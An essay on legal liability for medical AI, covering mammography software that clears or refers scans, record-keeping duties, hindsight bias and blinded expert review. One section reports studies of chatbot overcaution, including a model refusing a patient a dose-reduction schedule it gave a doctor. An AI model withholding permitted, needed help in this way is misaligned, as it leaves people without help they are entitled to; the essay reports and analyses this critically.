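In the second version, the software estimated a 0.02% chance of cancer. The image was sharp, the developer had tested the system on that scanner, and a second model gave the same result. The expected cost of clearing the scan was $20, a tenth of the cost of referral. The hospital would have to refer about 5,000 scans like hers to find one cancer, at a cost of $1 million, which is too much even if a missed cancer does $500,000 of harm. She should lose her claim for failure to abstain, just as Morrissey could not establish negligence over the cells that Medlab's screener missed in 2012.

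She may have a different claim, about design and testing. If radiologists who look at the scan say the tumour is obvious, the software's low estimate was badly wrong, and she can ask why the developer's tests did not reveal the problem. The first claim is easier to prove because the warning existed and somebody chose to ignore it.

### Can software recognise its own doubt?

A defendant might object that the first version is too convenient, because software often gives high confidence scores to cases it handles badly. The defendant could argue that no one can act on uncertainty the system didn't report.

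*Penney* provides part of the answer, because the judge asked what a careful screener would have noticed, regardless of what this one noticed. The Court of Appeal said that Mrs Penney's screener had failed to refer the slide because of either poor training or the way he or she examined it, and the court did not need to decide which. By the same reasoning, a court should ask what a reasonably designed system in a reasonably run hospital would have detected. Otherwise a developer could avoid the duty to abstain by building a system that doesn't measure uncertainty at all.

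That answer has limits, because some errors give no usable signal and a court that knows about a tumour can always imagine a check that would have found it. The claimant should have to identify a check that was available at the time, show that it would have singled out her scan, and account for the other scans it would have sent to a radiologist. She could easily do this if the check was a list of tested scanners, but might not be able to if it was a proposed program for detecting "strange images" and nobody can say how many healthy women it would also have flagged.

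### Warnings and crowded queues

Developers may prefer to have the system answer every question and add a warning that the answer could be wrong. This works if the person who receives the warning can act on it. A hospital can respond to a notice that the software has not been tested on its new scanners. But the woman in the running case could do little with a sentence at the bottom of her letter saying that no test is perfect, because that sentence applies equally to every letter the hospital sends.

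A specific warning, such as "We could not read part of your scan, so please book another", is different because it is a referral. Dr Cliona Murphy, who chaired the Irish obstetricians' institute, told Reilly that clinicians learn not to say "all-clear", because every test produces false negatives. More careful wording can reduce false reassurance, but it does not excuse a hospital for failing to follow up a doubt about a particular scan.

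The objection that referrals will swamp the staff is stronger than the judges in *Penney* acknowledged. They mainly considered the burden of a needless referral on the woman herself, but the background report for the trial had warned that mass screening would be impossible if checkers or pathologists had to report every smear. In mammography, a false alarm can also lead to a biopsy. Moving the hospital's software from the middle threshold to the low one would add about 166 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

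British experience shows that a rule of referring doubtful smears can work, but not that it would work with any amount of referral. The objection is therefore a reason to measure the burden of referral properly, and it has little force where only a few scans stand out as doubtful, as in the first version of the woman's case.

### When saying too little causes harm

A system can also injure people by declining to answer. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which doctors had consulted specialists. It found that 76.6% of the models' errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test, and that the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The result shows that a developer can't ensure that medical advice is safe by counting only its false statements, though leaving out a test is not the same as openly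 declining to answer.

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tried to measure excessive caution directly. He wrote 60 clinical scenarios and collected 3,600 answers from six models. Each answer could receive one score for harmful statements and another for harmful omissions. In 22 pairs of scenarios, a patient asked about a problem in one version and a doctor asked about much the same problem in the other.

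A patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a tranquilliser, for three years. Her psychiatrist has retired, she must wait six weeks for a new one, her family doctor will not prescribe the drug, and she has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so she asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five graded answers. When a psychiatrist asked on behalf of such a patient, it gave a schedule all five times.

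Answers to patients scored worse for omissions than answers to doctors, by an average of 0.38 points on a scale of 0 to 4 across five models, when Opus graded them. When Gemini 3 Flash graded them, the gap was 0.22 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36) and was positive in 18 of the 22 pairs. Gringras left out a sixth model, GPT-5.2, because a third of its answers to doctors were blank, nearly all of them after it had used up the permitted length.

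So there is probably a real gap, but it is small, and its size depends on the grader. Opus gave itself the largest gap of the five models, 0.65, while Gemini put Opus's gap at only 0.06. Opus marked 551 answers as having a harmful omission, and Gemini marked 477 of those as having none. Two physicians who graded 100 answers agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the scoring guide, which treats a refusal leniently if it sends the patient to help she could use. A court might agree with that leniency.

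The patient's and doctor's questions in every pair also differed in at least one clinical detail, not only in who was asking, and the graders used different model answers for the two questions in 14 pairs. Gringras chose scenarios in which safety training and medical need were likely to conflict, so the results do not show how often ordinary users receive too little help. The results date from February 2026, and developers have since released newer models.

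The alprazolam example is less clear than it looks. Opus told the patient that stopping suddenly was dangerous, described the signs of an emergency, and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. Gringras accepts in the reference answer that ten days is too short to reduce the dose safely. Responsible doctors could disagree about whether to give her a schedule to follow without supervision. If she replied that she had already tried all of Opus's suggestions, refusing again would be much harder to defend.

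### Help once begun

In *Defensive AI* (2026), Gringras argues that developers could be liable for this kind of withholding. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. But under section 323 of the American Law Institute's second restatement of torts, a person who undertakes to help must use reasonable care. A careless helper is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or if the other person was harmed because they relied on the help.

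Gringras illustrates the rule with two New York cases. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), department store staff moved a sick customer to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had no duty to treat her, but moving her kept her away from anyone else who might have called an ambulance. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), a city had regularly posted a guard at a school crossing, and parents relied on the guard being there. One day the guard was absent and a car hit a child. The court held the city liable.

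His main example is a woman who tells a chatbot that she has headaches, worsening peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. These could be signs of a pituitary tumour. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes, so she stops worrying and does not see a doctor, though she might have if the chatbot had said nothing.

English law can reach a similar result. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours in the emergency department, when a nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He went home after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court found the trust negligent because it had to take care not to mislead him about when he would get help, even though it didn't have to diagnose him at the desk.

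The argument is convincing when a chatbot falsely reassures someone, but much weaker when it openly refuses to answer. A chatbot that says "I can't assess these symptoms, and you should see a doctor today" has not given the woman a reason to stay at home. The alprazolam patient received a warning and a list of places to try, so she would have trouble showing that the answer left her worse off than no answer. *IatroBench*'s best-known example therefore does not fit the strongest legal argument in *Defensive AI*.

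Gringras also argues that withholding information could be a design defect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. Claimants in many states must prove that a safer design was possible, and Gringras says the developer has already built one, because the same model gives fuller answers to doctors. But a doctor can examine the patient, monitor her and change the dose. An answer a doctor can use safely may be dangerous for a patient alone at home, so a claimant would still have to prove that the fuller answer was safer for the patient.

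*Defensive AI* also overstates the evidence. It calls the withholding deterministic and systematic, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.22 points and a large disagreement between graders. That doesn't undermine its central warning. Developers who train models to say as little as possible may avoid claims over bad advice, but they can still face claims from people who were reassured by a vague answer.

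### A duty that covers both errors

A sensible duty would require comparing the harm of answering with the harm of declining for the person who needs the answer. Referring a woman to a radiologist down the corridor does little harm, but referring a patient to a psychiatrist she cannot see for six weeks may do great harm if her pills run out in ten days. Before declining to answer the second patient, the system should tell her the main danger, the signs of an emergency and somewhere she can go today.

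Developers would have to test for both kinds of error on the same cases. A developer that reports only one kind can lower its rate of dangerous advice by refusing more often, or its rate of refusals by guessing. The tests should include cases where caution is correct. *IatroBench* has six, including a request for an insulin dose from someone who has not given the information needed to calculate it. The right response is to ask for that information and explain why it matters.

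The duty should let a developer choose the more cautious course where responsible doctors would disagree about giving a patient a particular instruction, provided the answer makes clear what it has left out and where the patient can get it. The developer should not present a partial answer as a full assessment. A hospital owes the woman more than the developer of a general chatbot does, because it has accepted her as a patient and cannot simply decline to deal with her.

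The hospital could therefore be liable for abstaining too often. Suppose that after the first lawsuit it lowers the threshold so far that the software refers 200 scans a month, but its radiologists have time to read only 120. After six months the backlog is 480 scans, which is four months' work. Another woman's scan, with a clearly visible tumour, waits in that queue while her cancer spreads. The software was right to refer her, but the hospital chose the threshold without checking whether its radiologists could keep up.

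## What must be recorded and disclosed

The patient whose scan waited in the queue could prove most of her case by showing how many scans the software referred each month and how many the radiologists read. The woman whose scan the software cleared needs to know much more, including which version scored her scan, what score it gave, whether any check marked the image as unreliable, and why the hospital used that threshold. She has none of this information herself, so if neither the hospital nor the developer kept it, a court may be unable to tell whether the miss was unavoidable or careless.

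### What each party should keep

The developer's most useful records are its test results, broken down by patient group and scanner. Nobody can tell from an overall miss rate of one in ten whether the developer knew that the system missed one in three cancers in dense breasts. The developer should also list known failures, with the date of each report and how it responded, and record why it chose the factory threshold. A dated note comparing missed cancers with false alarms at several settings is good evidence that somebody weighed the two, as *Bolitho* requires, and much better evidence than an explanation written after the lawsuit begins.

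The hospital should keep the results of its local checks, the dates of every change to the software, scanners or settings, and a list of incidents. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wants evidence of oversight to include a named reviewer, the events that make the reviewer step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, because an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It adds that many firms have a retention policy but cannot show that the policy covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

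A radiologist who works with the software should record its output, her own finding, and her reason if the two differ. The record should also show whether she saw the software's answer before forming her own, because if she did, her agreement is weaker evidence that she read the scan independently. The image viewer can automatically log whether she opened the scan, which would reveal a case like the earlier example, where the radiologist approved an all-clear without looking.

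For the mammogram case, the minimum record would be this:

| Keeper | Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Dated test results by age, breast density and scanner | Did the developer know the system was weaker for women like her? |
| Developer | Missed cancers and false alarms at each threshold it considered, with reasons for the factory setting | Did anyone weigh one against the other? |
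| Developer | Known failures, warnings sent, and a working copy of each released version | Did it know of a fault, and would a corrected version have flagged her scan? |
| Hospital | Results of the local check on its own past scans | Did the system work on this hospital's scanners and patients? |
| Hospital | Threshold, software version and scanner in use on the day, and who approved them | What produced her all-clear? |
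| Hospital | Her images, her score, any warning about the image, and her letter | Was there a detectable reason to refer her? |
| Hospital | Missed cancers it learned of, and when it told the developer | Should someone have acted before her scan, or rechecked it afterwards? |
| Radiologist | Nothing for this scan. For a referred scan, the software's output, her own finding and her reason for any disagreement | Did she use her own judgement? |

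A working copy of the software is a record that is easy to overlook. A&O Shearman report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experiments, such as simulations with different inputs, to help prove causation. An expert can't run those experiments if the developer has overwritten the version used in the disputed case.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems, but these rules do not apply yet. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and the mammogram system would normally be one of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products,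 and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. Meanwhile, the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation already requires the developer of a medical device to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after putting the last device on the market.

The AI Act will require more specific documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, the system's accuracy overall and for specific groups, the changes made during its life, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The annex does not mention thresholds, but a screening system's threshold is plainly a main design choice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, the developer must keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market,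 but the article does not require the developer to show it to patients.

High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs detailed enough to help identify risks and to let the developer and the deployer monitor the system. The Act lists specific items to log, such as the start and end time of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. A developer could therefore argue that its mammogram log need not contain the score or the threshold. The argument is weak because the system works by comparing the two, and monitoring it without them is hardly possible. Still, a clearer rule would have prevented the argument.

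The developer and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* sets out the developer's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's. The woman found her lump after 14 months, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six would have lost hers eight months before she had any reason to ask. If a programme invites women every two or three years, many missed cancers will surface between appointments, and logs deleted before then have not been kept long enough to suit the system's purpose. The simplest policy is to keep the logs for as long as the images. If the software runs on the developer's computers, the hospital may not control any logs, so its purchase contract should guarantee access to them.

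Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system and, if normal use may be creating a risk, to tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. A hospital cannot do this if it never records which of the women it cleared were later diagnosed with cancer.

Two of the 2026 amendments could weaken these duties. The first lets a developer that starts selling a system in 2027 keep selling the same model after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements, if it doesn't significantly change the design. (If the system is intended for public authorities, its developer and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.) This exemption gives developers a reason to leave a design alone even when use reveals faults. The second requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where medical-device law and similar rules protect people equally well, so that developers can skip the matching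 parts of the AI Act. This power covers the articles on documentation, logging and instructions, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

### Getting the records before a court

Records that only a regulator can see are of little use to the woman. For products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's Product Liability Directive helps her obtain the records from the developer, through the national laws that implement it.

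Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log with a million lines. The developer can ask for evidence from the claimant on similar terms.

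Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but gives her several presumptions, all of which the developer can rebut. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

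In the directive's preamble, one example of a broken safety rule is a product that lacks a legally required logging function. That example will matter for the mammogram system only once the AI Act's logging duty applies to it.

If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. This could decide the earlier example, in which new scanners doubled the missed cancers from 6 to 12, so there was an even chance that the fault had caused any given miss. If the court finds the system defective on those scanners, she no longer has to show that her cancer was one of the extra six. The developer would have to show that it was not, perhaps by running her scan through a corrected version of the system and finding that it also misses the cancer.

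A final presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused her injury. Under the preamble, she need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove. National courts will have to decide how far below the ordinary standard of proof "likely" falls.

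These rules have a gap when nobody kept the evidence. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a developer can argue that a log it deleted years ago is no longer at its disposal. The presumption for excessive difficulty may then help the woman, but a developer that kept almost nothing could still be better off than one that kept everything and refused to hand it over. The directive concerns claims against manufacturers and certain other suppliers, so it gives her no presumption against a hospital that only used the system. The Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

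### American rules on records and transparency

In the United States, federal regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require a screening facility to keep a patient's mammograms and reports for at least five years, or ten if she has no more mammograms there, and longer where state law requires it. Each report must name the physician who interpreted the images. A hospital that let software clear scans alone would have no physician to name, so the running case could not arise in the United States under the ordinary rules.

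The same regulations require facilities to follow up positive results. If a facility learns that a patient it screened has breast cancer, it must also review her earlier mammograms. These requirements produce something close to the record a court needs, but they were designed for human readers and do not require the facility to store an AI system's score or version. For most other medical records, retention periods depend mainly on state law.

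Transparency rules for clinical software are patchier. A 2024 federal rule required makers of certified health-record systems to give clinicians information about the predictive tools they supply, including how developers trained and tested them, but in December 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement. The rule was not aimed at mammography products sold separately. Software that analyses medical images is a medical device under federal law, so the Food and Drug Administration regulates its labelling. The American Medical Association wants more transparency than this. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, a non-binding policy position, it promises to promote enough transparency for physicians to make sound decisions with these tools, including information about data sources.

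### What follows when a record is missing

A missing record can be a breach in itself, evidence of poor care, or a reason to shift the burden of proof. Legal systems differ over which of these they accept.

Under the AI Act, failing to keep a required record will be an infringement even if nobody is hurt, and fines for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in a negligence claim, a gap in the records leads to compensation only if it helped cause the harm. If the software had warned that the woman's image was unreliable, and nobody followed up because the hospital failed to save the warning, the missing record would be part of the reason her cancer went untreated. If the hospital deleted a log after her diagnosis, the deletion could not have caused her injury, even if it looks suspicious.

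English courts mainly treat a missing record as evidence. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce's view is that a court can draw inferences against a defendant, or treat the claimant's evidence more benevolently, where the defendant's failure to record or keep information contributed to the uncertainty. The Court of Appeal took that approach in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships and then argued that a worker could not prove the noise had been excessive. The court still needs some evidence to work from. If the hospital lost the woman's score but radiologists agree from the images that her tumour was obvious, the court could infer that a working system should have flagged it, but it may have little basis for that inference if the hospital lost the images too.

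American federal courts set stricter conditions for penalising the loss of electronic evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only where a party should have preserved the information because litigation was under way or foreseeable, did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot replace it. A judge can then order measures to remedy the disadvantage to the other side, but can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A hospital that deleted its logs every six months under an ordinary policy, before anyone had complained, would probably face no penalty.

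State courts hear most malpractice claims, and some shift the burden of proof when records are missing. In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), a patient had an ectopic pregnancy after a sterilisation operation, and the hospital could not produce the surgeon's report of the operation. The Florida Supreme Court held that if the missing record hinders the patient's case, the hospital must prove that it was not negligent. Germany has a narrower rule, under which a court presumes that a doctor did not take a medically necessary measure if the doctor did not record it or did not keep the file (section 630h of the Civil Code). The Product Liability Directive also shifts the burden, but only for the manufacturers and suppliers it covers.

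The German rule is the best model for AI because the court presumes only what the missing record would have shown. If the hospital cannot show that anyone checked the quality of the woman's image, the court should presume that nobody did. If it cannot say which version scored her scan, the court should presume it was the faulty one. Neither gap justifies presuming that her tumour was visible, because the radiologists can judge that from the images. Florida's rule requires the hospital to prove that it wasn't negligent at all. That makes sense when the missing document is the only account of an operation, but it is too severe when a log is missing one field.

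### Telling hospitals and patients about errors

A hospital can't choose a sensible threshold without the developer's error rates. From August 2028, the developer's instructions must give the system's accuracy, the measures used, and any known circumstances that could affect it, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The instructions must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", but the documentation for regulators has to cover it. Results for dense breasts seem appropriate for a mammography manual. The hospital should also ask for the number of missed cancers and false alarms at each threshold.

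The AI Act gives the woman herself much less. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when certain systems make or assist decisions about them, but only for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which do not include screening mammography. EU data protection law helps a little by letting her request a copy of her personal data, which should include her scan and its score, but she has to know the score exists to ask for it.

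National law may require more. A&O Shearman report the taskforce's view that a professional who is not open with a client about where AI has been used may be in breach of duty. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court also held that doctors must tell patients about material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. Many women would surely want to know that no radiologist had looked at their scans. But to win damages on this ground, a woman would have to show that she would have acted differently had she known, for instance by paying for a second reading.

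Since September 2024, US federal rules have required mammography facilities to tell each woman whether her breasts are dense and to explain that dense tissue makes cancer harder to find. A similar notice for the hospital's software could read: "Of every 10,000 women we screen, about 60 have breast cancer. Our software wrongly clears about 6 of them. No radiologist has looked at your scan." The false omission rate alone, one wrong all-clear in 1,575, would be accurate but too reassuring, while "misses one cancer in ten" would alarm women who are very unlikely to have cancer. The notice covers both and would fit on the letter she received.

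Hospitals also have to decide what to tell patients after an audit. According to Hayes Solicitors, auditors re-examined Ruth Morrissey's two smears after her diagnosis in 2014 and reported that both original results were wrong. The screening programme had the findings by 2015, but she did not learn of them until mid-2018, when she made inquiries herself. The High Court awarded €10,000 in nominal damages against the Health Service Executive for not telling her, separately from the damages for the misread smears.

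The sum was small, perhaps because Morrissey already knew that she had cancer and the silence did not delay her diagnosis. An audit of software could find cancers in women who still think they are healthy. Suppose the hospital reruns three months of scans through a corrected version, which flags 12 women the old version cleared. If the hospital says nothing for three years, cancer may spread in some of these women, who could then claim in full for that injury. The hospital should recall all 12 at once, before establishing whether anyone breached a duty by causing the original fault.

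### Costs, privacy and reasons not to look

Storing these records costs little. If each woman's log takes up 10 kilobytes, the logs for 10,000 women a year take up 100 megabytes, roughly the size of a single set of mammogram images. Keeping old versions of the software working costs more, as does paying people to write the documentation. The amended AI Act lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation. This is reasonable as long as they must still report accuracy by patient group, since their patients face the same risks.

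Privacy is a more serious concern, because the logs contain health information and testing for unequal performance may require data on ethnicity. The amendments added Article 4a to the Act, which lets developers and deployers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and when other data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A later claimant might want that data, but the test results will usually be enough. The developer can keep the number of cancers missed in each group after deleting the individual records. A hospital can label its logs with codes and store the key separately.

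Doctors complain that record-keeping wastes their time and exposes them to blame. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the images, and that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false alarm. This can slow them down and add to resentment and burnout. At the hospital's middle threshold, a radiologist who took a minute to explain why she dismissed each of the 496 false alarms would spend about eight hours per 10,000 women screened. That is manageable, but people who write the same explanation hundreds of times soon start pasting it in. A standard sentence saying that the radiologist "reviewed and considered the AI output" protects nobody, because it would appear whether or not she had looked. The computer should record the score, the times and the images opened, and the radiologist should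 write a reason only where the software rated the case highly suspicious or she overrode a specific warning.

The hardest objection is that firms may avoid looking for faults because claimants can use the findings against them. Suppose a fault has already caused 40 missed cancers and will cause 40 more next year, and the developer must pay $100,000 in damages for each claim that is proven. If the developer investigates, it prevents the next 40, but the first 40 women can use its report to prove their claims, and it pays $4 million. If it does not investigate, 80 women are harmed, but perhaps only one in ten can prove her claim without the report, so the developer pays $800,000. These figures are invented, but any developer whose faults are hard to prove from outside has some incentive not to investigate.

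One remedy is to stop claimants from using the report. If only one in ten of the first 40 women could then win, investigating would cost the developer $400,000 in damages, half of what it would pay if it didn't investigate. Several laws already offer limited protection of this kind. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, and a 2005 federal statute protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations. Ireland's Patient Safety Act of 2023 requires health services to disclose serious incidents to patients but prevents the disclosure from counting as an admission of fault. English law gives defendants less protection. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered the disclosure of an internal accident report because preparing for litigation had not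 been its dominant purpose.

Secrecy would leave 36 of those first 40 women uncompensated. Alternatively, if a developer received reports that fitted a pattern and did not investigate, a court could presume that an investigation would have found the fault. If more than half of the 80 women could win with that presumption, failing to investigate would cost the developer more than $4 million, so investigating would be cheaper.

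Courts can protect an investigator's opinions about who was to blame while leaving the facts open to claimants. The score, the software version, the number of missed cancers and the date of each report should never become secret just because someone copied them into an internal review.

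## Proving breach after the harm is known

Even if the hospital and the developer kept every relevant record, everyone who examines those records will know that the woman had cancer, which nobody knew when the software cleared her scan. An expert who knows where the tumour grew will look there first, and may sincerely believe that any competent reader would have seen it.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

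Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning of it. Brady cites a 1993 study that measured this effect using earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had shown up on a later one. Reviewers who did not know about the later findings identified signs of cancer on 41% of the earlier scans, while reviewers who did know identified them on 75%. Brady also cites a lung cancer study in which reviewers could find 90% of the cancers on earlier chest X-rays, in one case on an X-ray taken 53 months before.

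The radiologist Leonard Berlin, whom Brady quotes, says that once a lawyer has pointed out a lesion and jurors can see it for themselves, they find it hard to excuse a specialist who is paid to find lesions. But a radiologist has to search the whole image, usually among many normal ones, and decide which faint shadows matter, while a juror sees one image with an arrow on it and only has to agree that something is there. Most of radiologists' misses are failures to notice an abnormality, and the arrow removes that difficulty.

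Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by how badly it turned out. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases of injury under anaesthesia. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

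Both biases can also distort judgements about the people who set up an AI system. When the hospital chose its threshold, it estimated that it would miss six cancers in every 10,000 women. At the trial, the court judges that choice knowing that one of those cancers was missed, and with the patient in the courtroom.

### Pap smears and the fear of a "zero-error" standard

American laboratories faced this problem in the 1990s, in lawsuits over Pap (cervical) smears. Paxton (2015) reports that claims rose sharply after new federal laboratory rules took effect in 1992. When a woman's latest smear showed a serious abnormality, laboratories were supposed to recheck her negative slides from the previous five years to help screeners learn from subtle cases. But these reviewers knew what they were looking for, and according to the pathologist Barbara Crothers, such reviews sometimes find something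 atypical in 50–90% of cases. Laboratories amended their old reports, and patients sued. In Rhode Island, the state ordered one hospital to recheck a series of slides, and 15 lawsuits followed, some from women who did not have cervical cancer.

Richard DeMay, a pathologist at the University of Chicago, told Oncology News International that the courts were applying "a zero-error standard by default". He said that even the best laboratories miss at least 5–10% of positive smears, and he wanted courts to judge each error in the context of the laboratory's overall performance. Patrick Malone Law, a firm that represents patients, compares this to a trucking company that defends a driver who fell asleep at the wheel by citing its other drivers' good records. The comparison is fair, and the English court in *Penney* rejected much the same defence. But DeMay's complaint was also legitimate, because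 a patient can make almost any miss look careless if an expert with hindsight can find abnormal cells on most missed slides.

The College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology, whose members read such slides, responded with guidelines for lawsuits. The guidelines called for blinded review, in which several reviewers examine the disputed slide mixed in with other normal and abnormal slides. The reviewers do not know which slide is in dispute or what happened to the patient. Under the guidelines, a laboratory was at fault only if the reviewers consistently found a significant abnormality that it had missed. Jack Bierig, a lawyer who helped develop the guidelines, compares the method to a police line-up.

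*Results of multiple‐slide, blinded review of Papanicolaou slides* (Renshaw, Holladay and Geils, 2005) describes the review of 135 disputed slides at a centre in South Carolina. The reviewers unanimously called about 10% of the slides abnormal and 4% normal, and disagreed about the rest. A single expert could be expected to call 56% abnormal.

At least part of the gap between 10% and 56% comes from requiring unanimity rather than from hindsight bias. If each of four reviewers independently had a 56% chance of calling a slide abnormal, all four would do so only about 10% of the time. The figures mainly show how often qualified people disagree about disputed slides. A patient or laboratory that needs only one favourable expert will therefore often find one.

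An earlier paper, *Blinded review of Papanicolaou smears in the context of litigation* (Renshaw, Young and Holladay, 2004), proposed a more reasonable rule than unanimity. The rule was meant to separate slides that routine screening would catch 80% of the time from slides it would catch 40% of the time. Under the suggested rule, screeners would reliably catch a slide if it is judged abnormal in at least seven of ten blinded reviews, and would not if it is judged abnormal in five or fewer. If the reviews are independent, a slide with an 80% chance of being caught gets at least seven abnormal verdicts about 88% of the time, and a slide with a 40% chance does so about 5% of the time. Using 15 or 20 reviews would distinguish the two kinds of slide better.

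Paxton reports that claims over these smears at one large insurer fell from an average of 19.7 a year in 1995 to 1997 to 1.4 a year in 2004 to 2010. The guidelines may have helped, though laboratories also adopted better slide preparation, automated screening and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

### *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the guidelines in *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014). Christina Adams had five Pap smears between January 2006 and September 2008. Screeners at the company, known as LabCorp, passed a slide to a pathologist only if they saw suspicious cells. In August 2009 Adams learned that she had cervical cancer, which had already spread to her lymph nodes.

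Adams's expert was Dorothy Rosenthal, a Johns Hopkins pathologist who had trained screeners for more than 40 years. Rosenthal examined the slides for about 90 minutes, knowing that Adams had cancer and without mixing in other patients' slides. She concluded that the screeners had missed abnormal cells that a newly qualified screener should have found. The trial judge excluded her testimony, largely because she had not carried out a blinded review, and Adams lost because she had no other evidence of breach.

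The appeals court reversed that decision and sent the case back, without deciding whether LabCorp had been negligent. It had several reasons:

- The guidelines were "policy proposals" by organisations whose members were the likely defendants. They required blinding for a patient's expert but not for a laboratory's, and LabCorp's own expert had not done a blinded review either.
- Other experts could check Rosenthal's opinion. She had photographed the cells and classified them with the same published system that LabCorp used, and LabCorp's expert had explained why she disagreed.
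- The risk of bias affected how much weight her testimony deserved. LabCorp could question her about it in front of the jury, and everybody knows that hindsight is "20/20".
- An expert does not have to recreate the defendant's working conditions. Otherwise, a patient who complained about a wrong dose would have to mix her file with others and send them all to several doctors.

Judge Garza agreed with the result but thought the majority was wrong to look for a "methodology" at all. In his view, Rosenthal was applying professional judgement, so her competence was enough to make her testimony admissible.

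Schachtman Law's *The Eleventh Circuit Confuses Adversarial and Methodological Bias, Manifestly Erroneously* argues that the court confused a witness's sympathies with a flaw in her method. Cross-examination can expose sympathy for cancer patients, but Rosenthal could have avoided hindsight bias altogether by reading the slides blind. The article adds that the College's guideline cited a study comparing blinded with unblinded review, although the court had complained that evidence was lacking. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A regrettable Eleventh Circuit expert testimony ruling*, the law professor David Bernstein calls blinded review a sensible way to meet Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, and says that the court quoted the rule but then applied an older, looser test. Crothers observes that screeners take at most ten minutes per slide, so Rosenthal's 90 minutes may mean that the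 cells were hard to find, although photography might explain some of the time.

The court was right to reject the guidelines as a condition for suing. A profession should not be able to decide what evidence its own patients need to bring a claim, especially when it asks nothing similar of its members. A patient may also be unable to pay for ten reviewers. But the court was too confident that knowing about hindsight bias lets jurors correct for it. The reviewers in the mammogram study read images for a living, and knowing the outcome still changed what they saw.

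A better rule would admit both kinds of testimony and give blinded review more weight, whichever side offers it. Bierig himself thinks the guidelines should treat both sides alike. *11th Circ. Pushback On Professional Litigation Guides* (2014), a Law360 article by defence lawyers, calls *Adams* a narrow opinion. *Adams* does not prevent either party from using blinded review. Federal judges may now examine such testimony more strictly, because a 2023 amendment to Rule 702 makes clear that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony probably meets the rule's requirements.

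The British Association for Cytopathology's *Guidance notes for medico-legal review of cytology material* (2023) tells reviewers to read a slide as they would have at the time, using the knowledge available then. A lawyer can also request a blind review, in which the reviewer gets the slide and the original request form but not the original result.

### Blinded review of an AI system's error

When software makes the disputed decision, the court needs to know both what the system does with the scan and what a person could have seen on it. The Pap smear method needs some changes to answer both:

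1. The developer preserves the exact version of the software, with its settings and threshold, and the hospital preserves the original image file.
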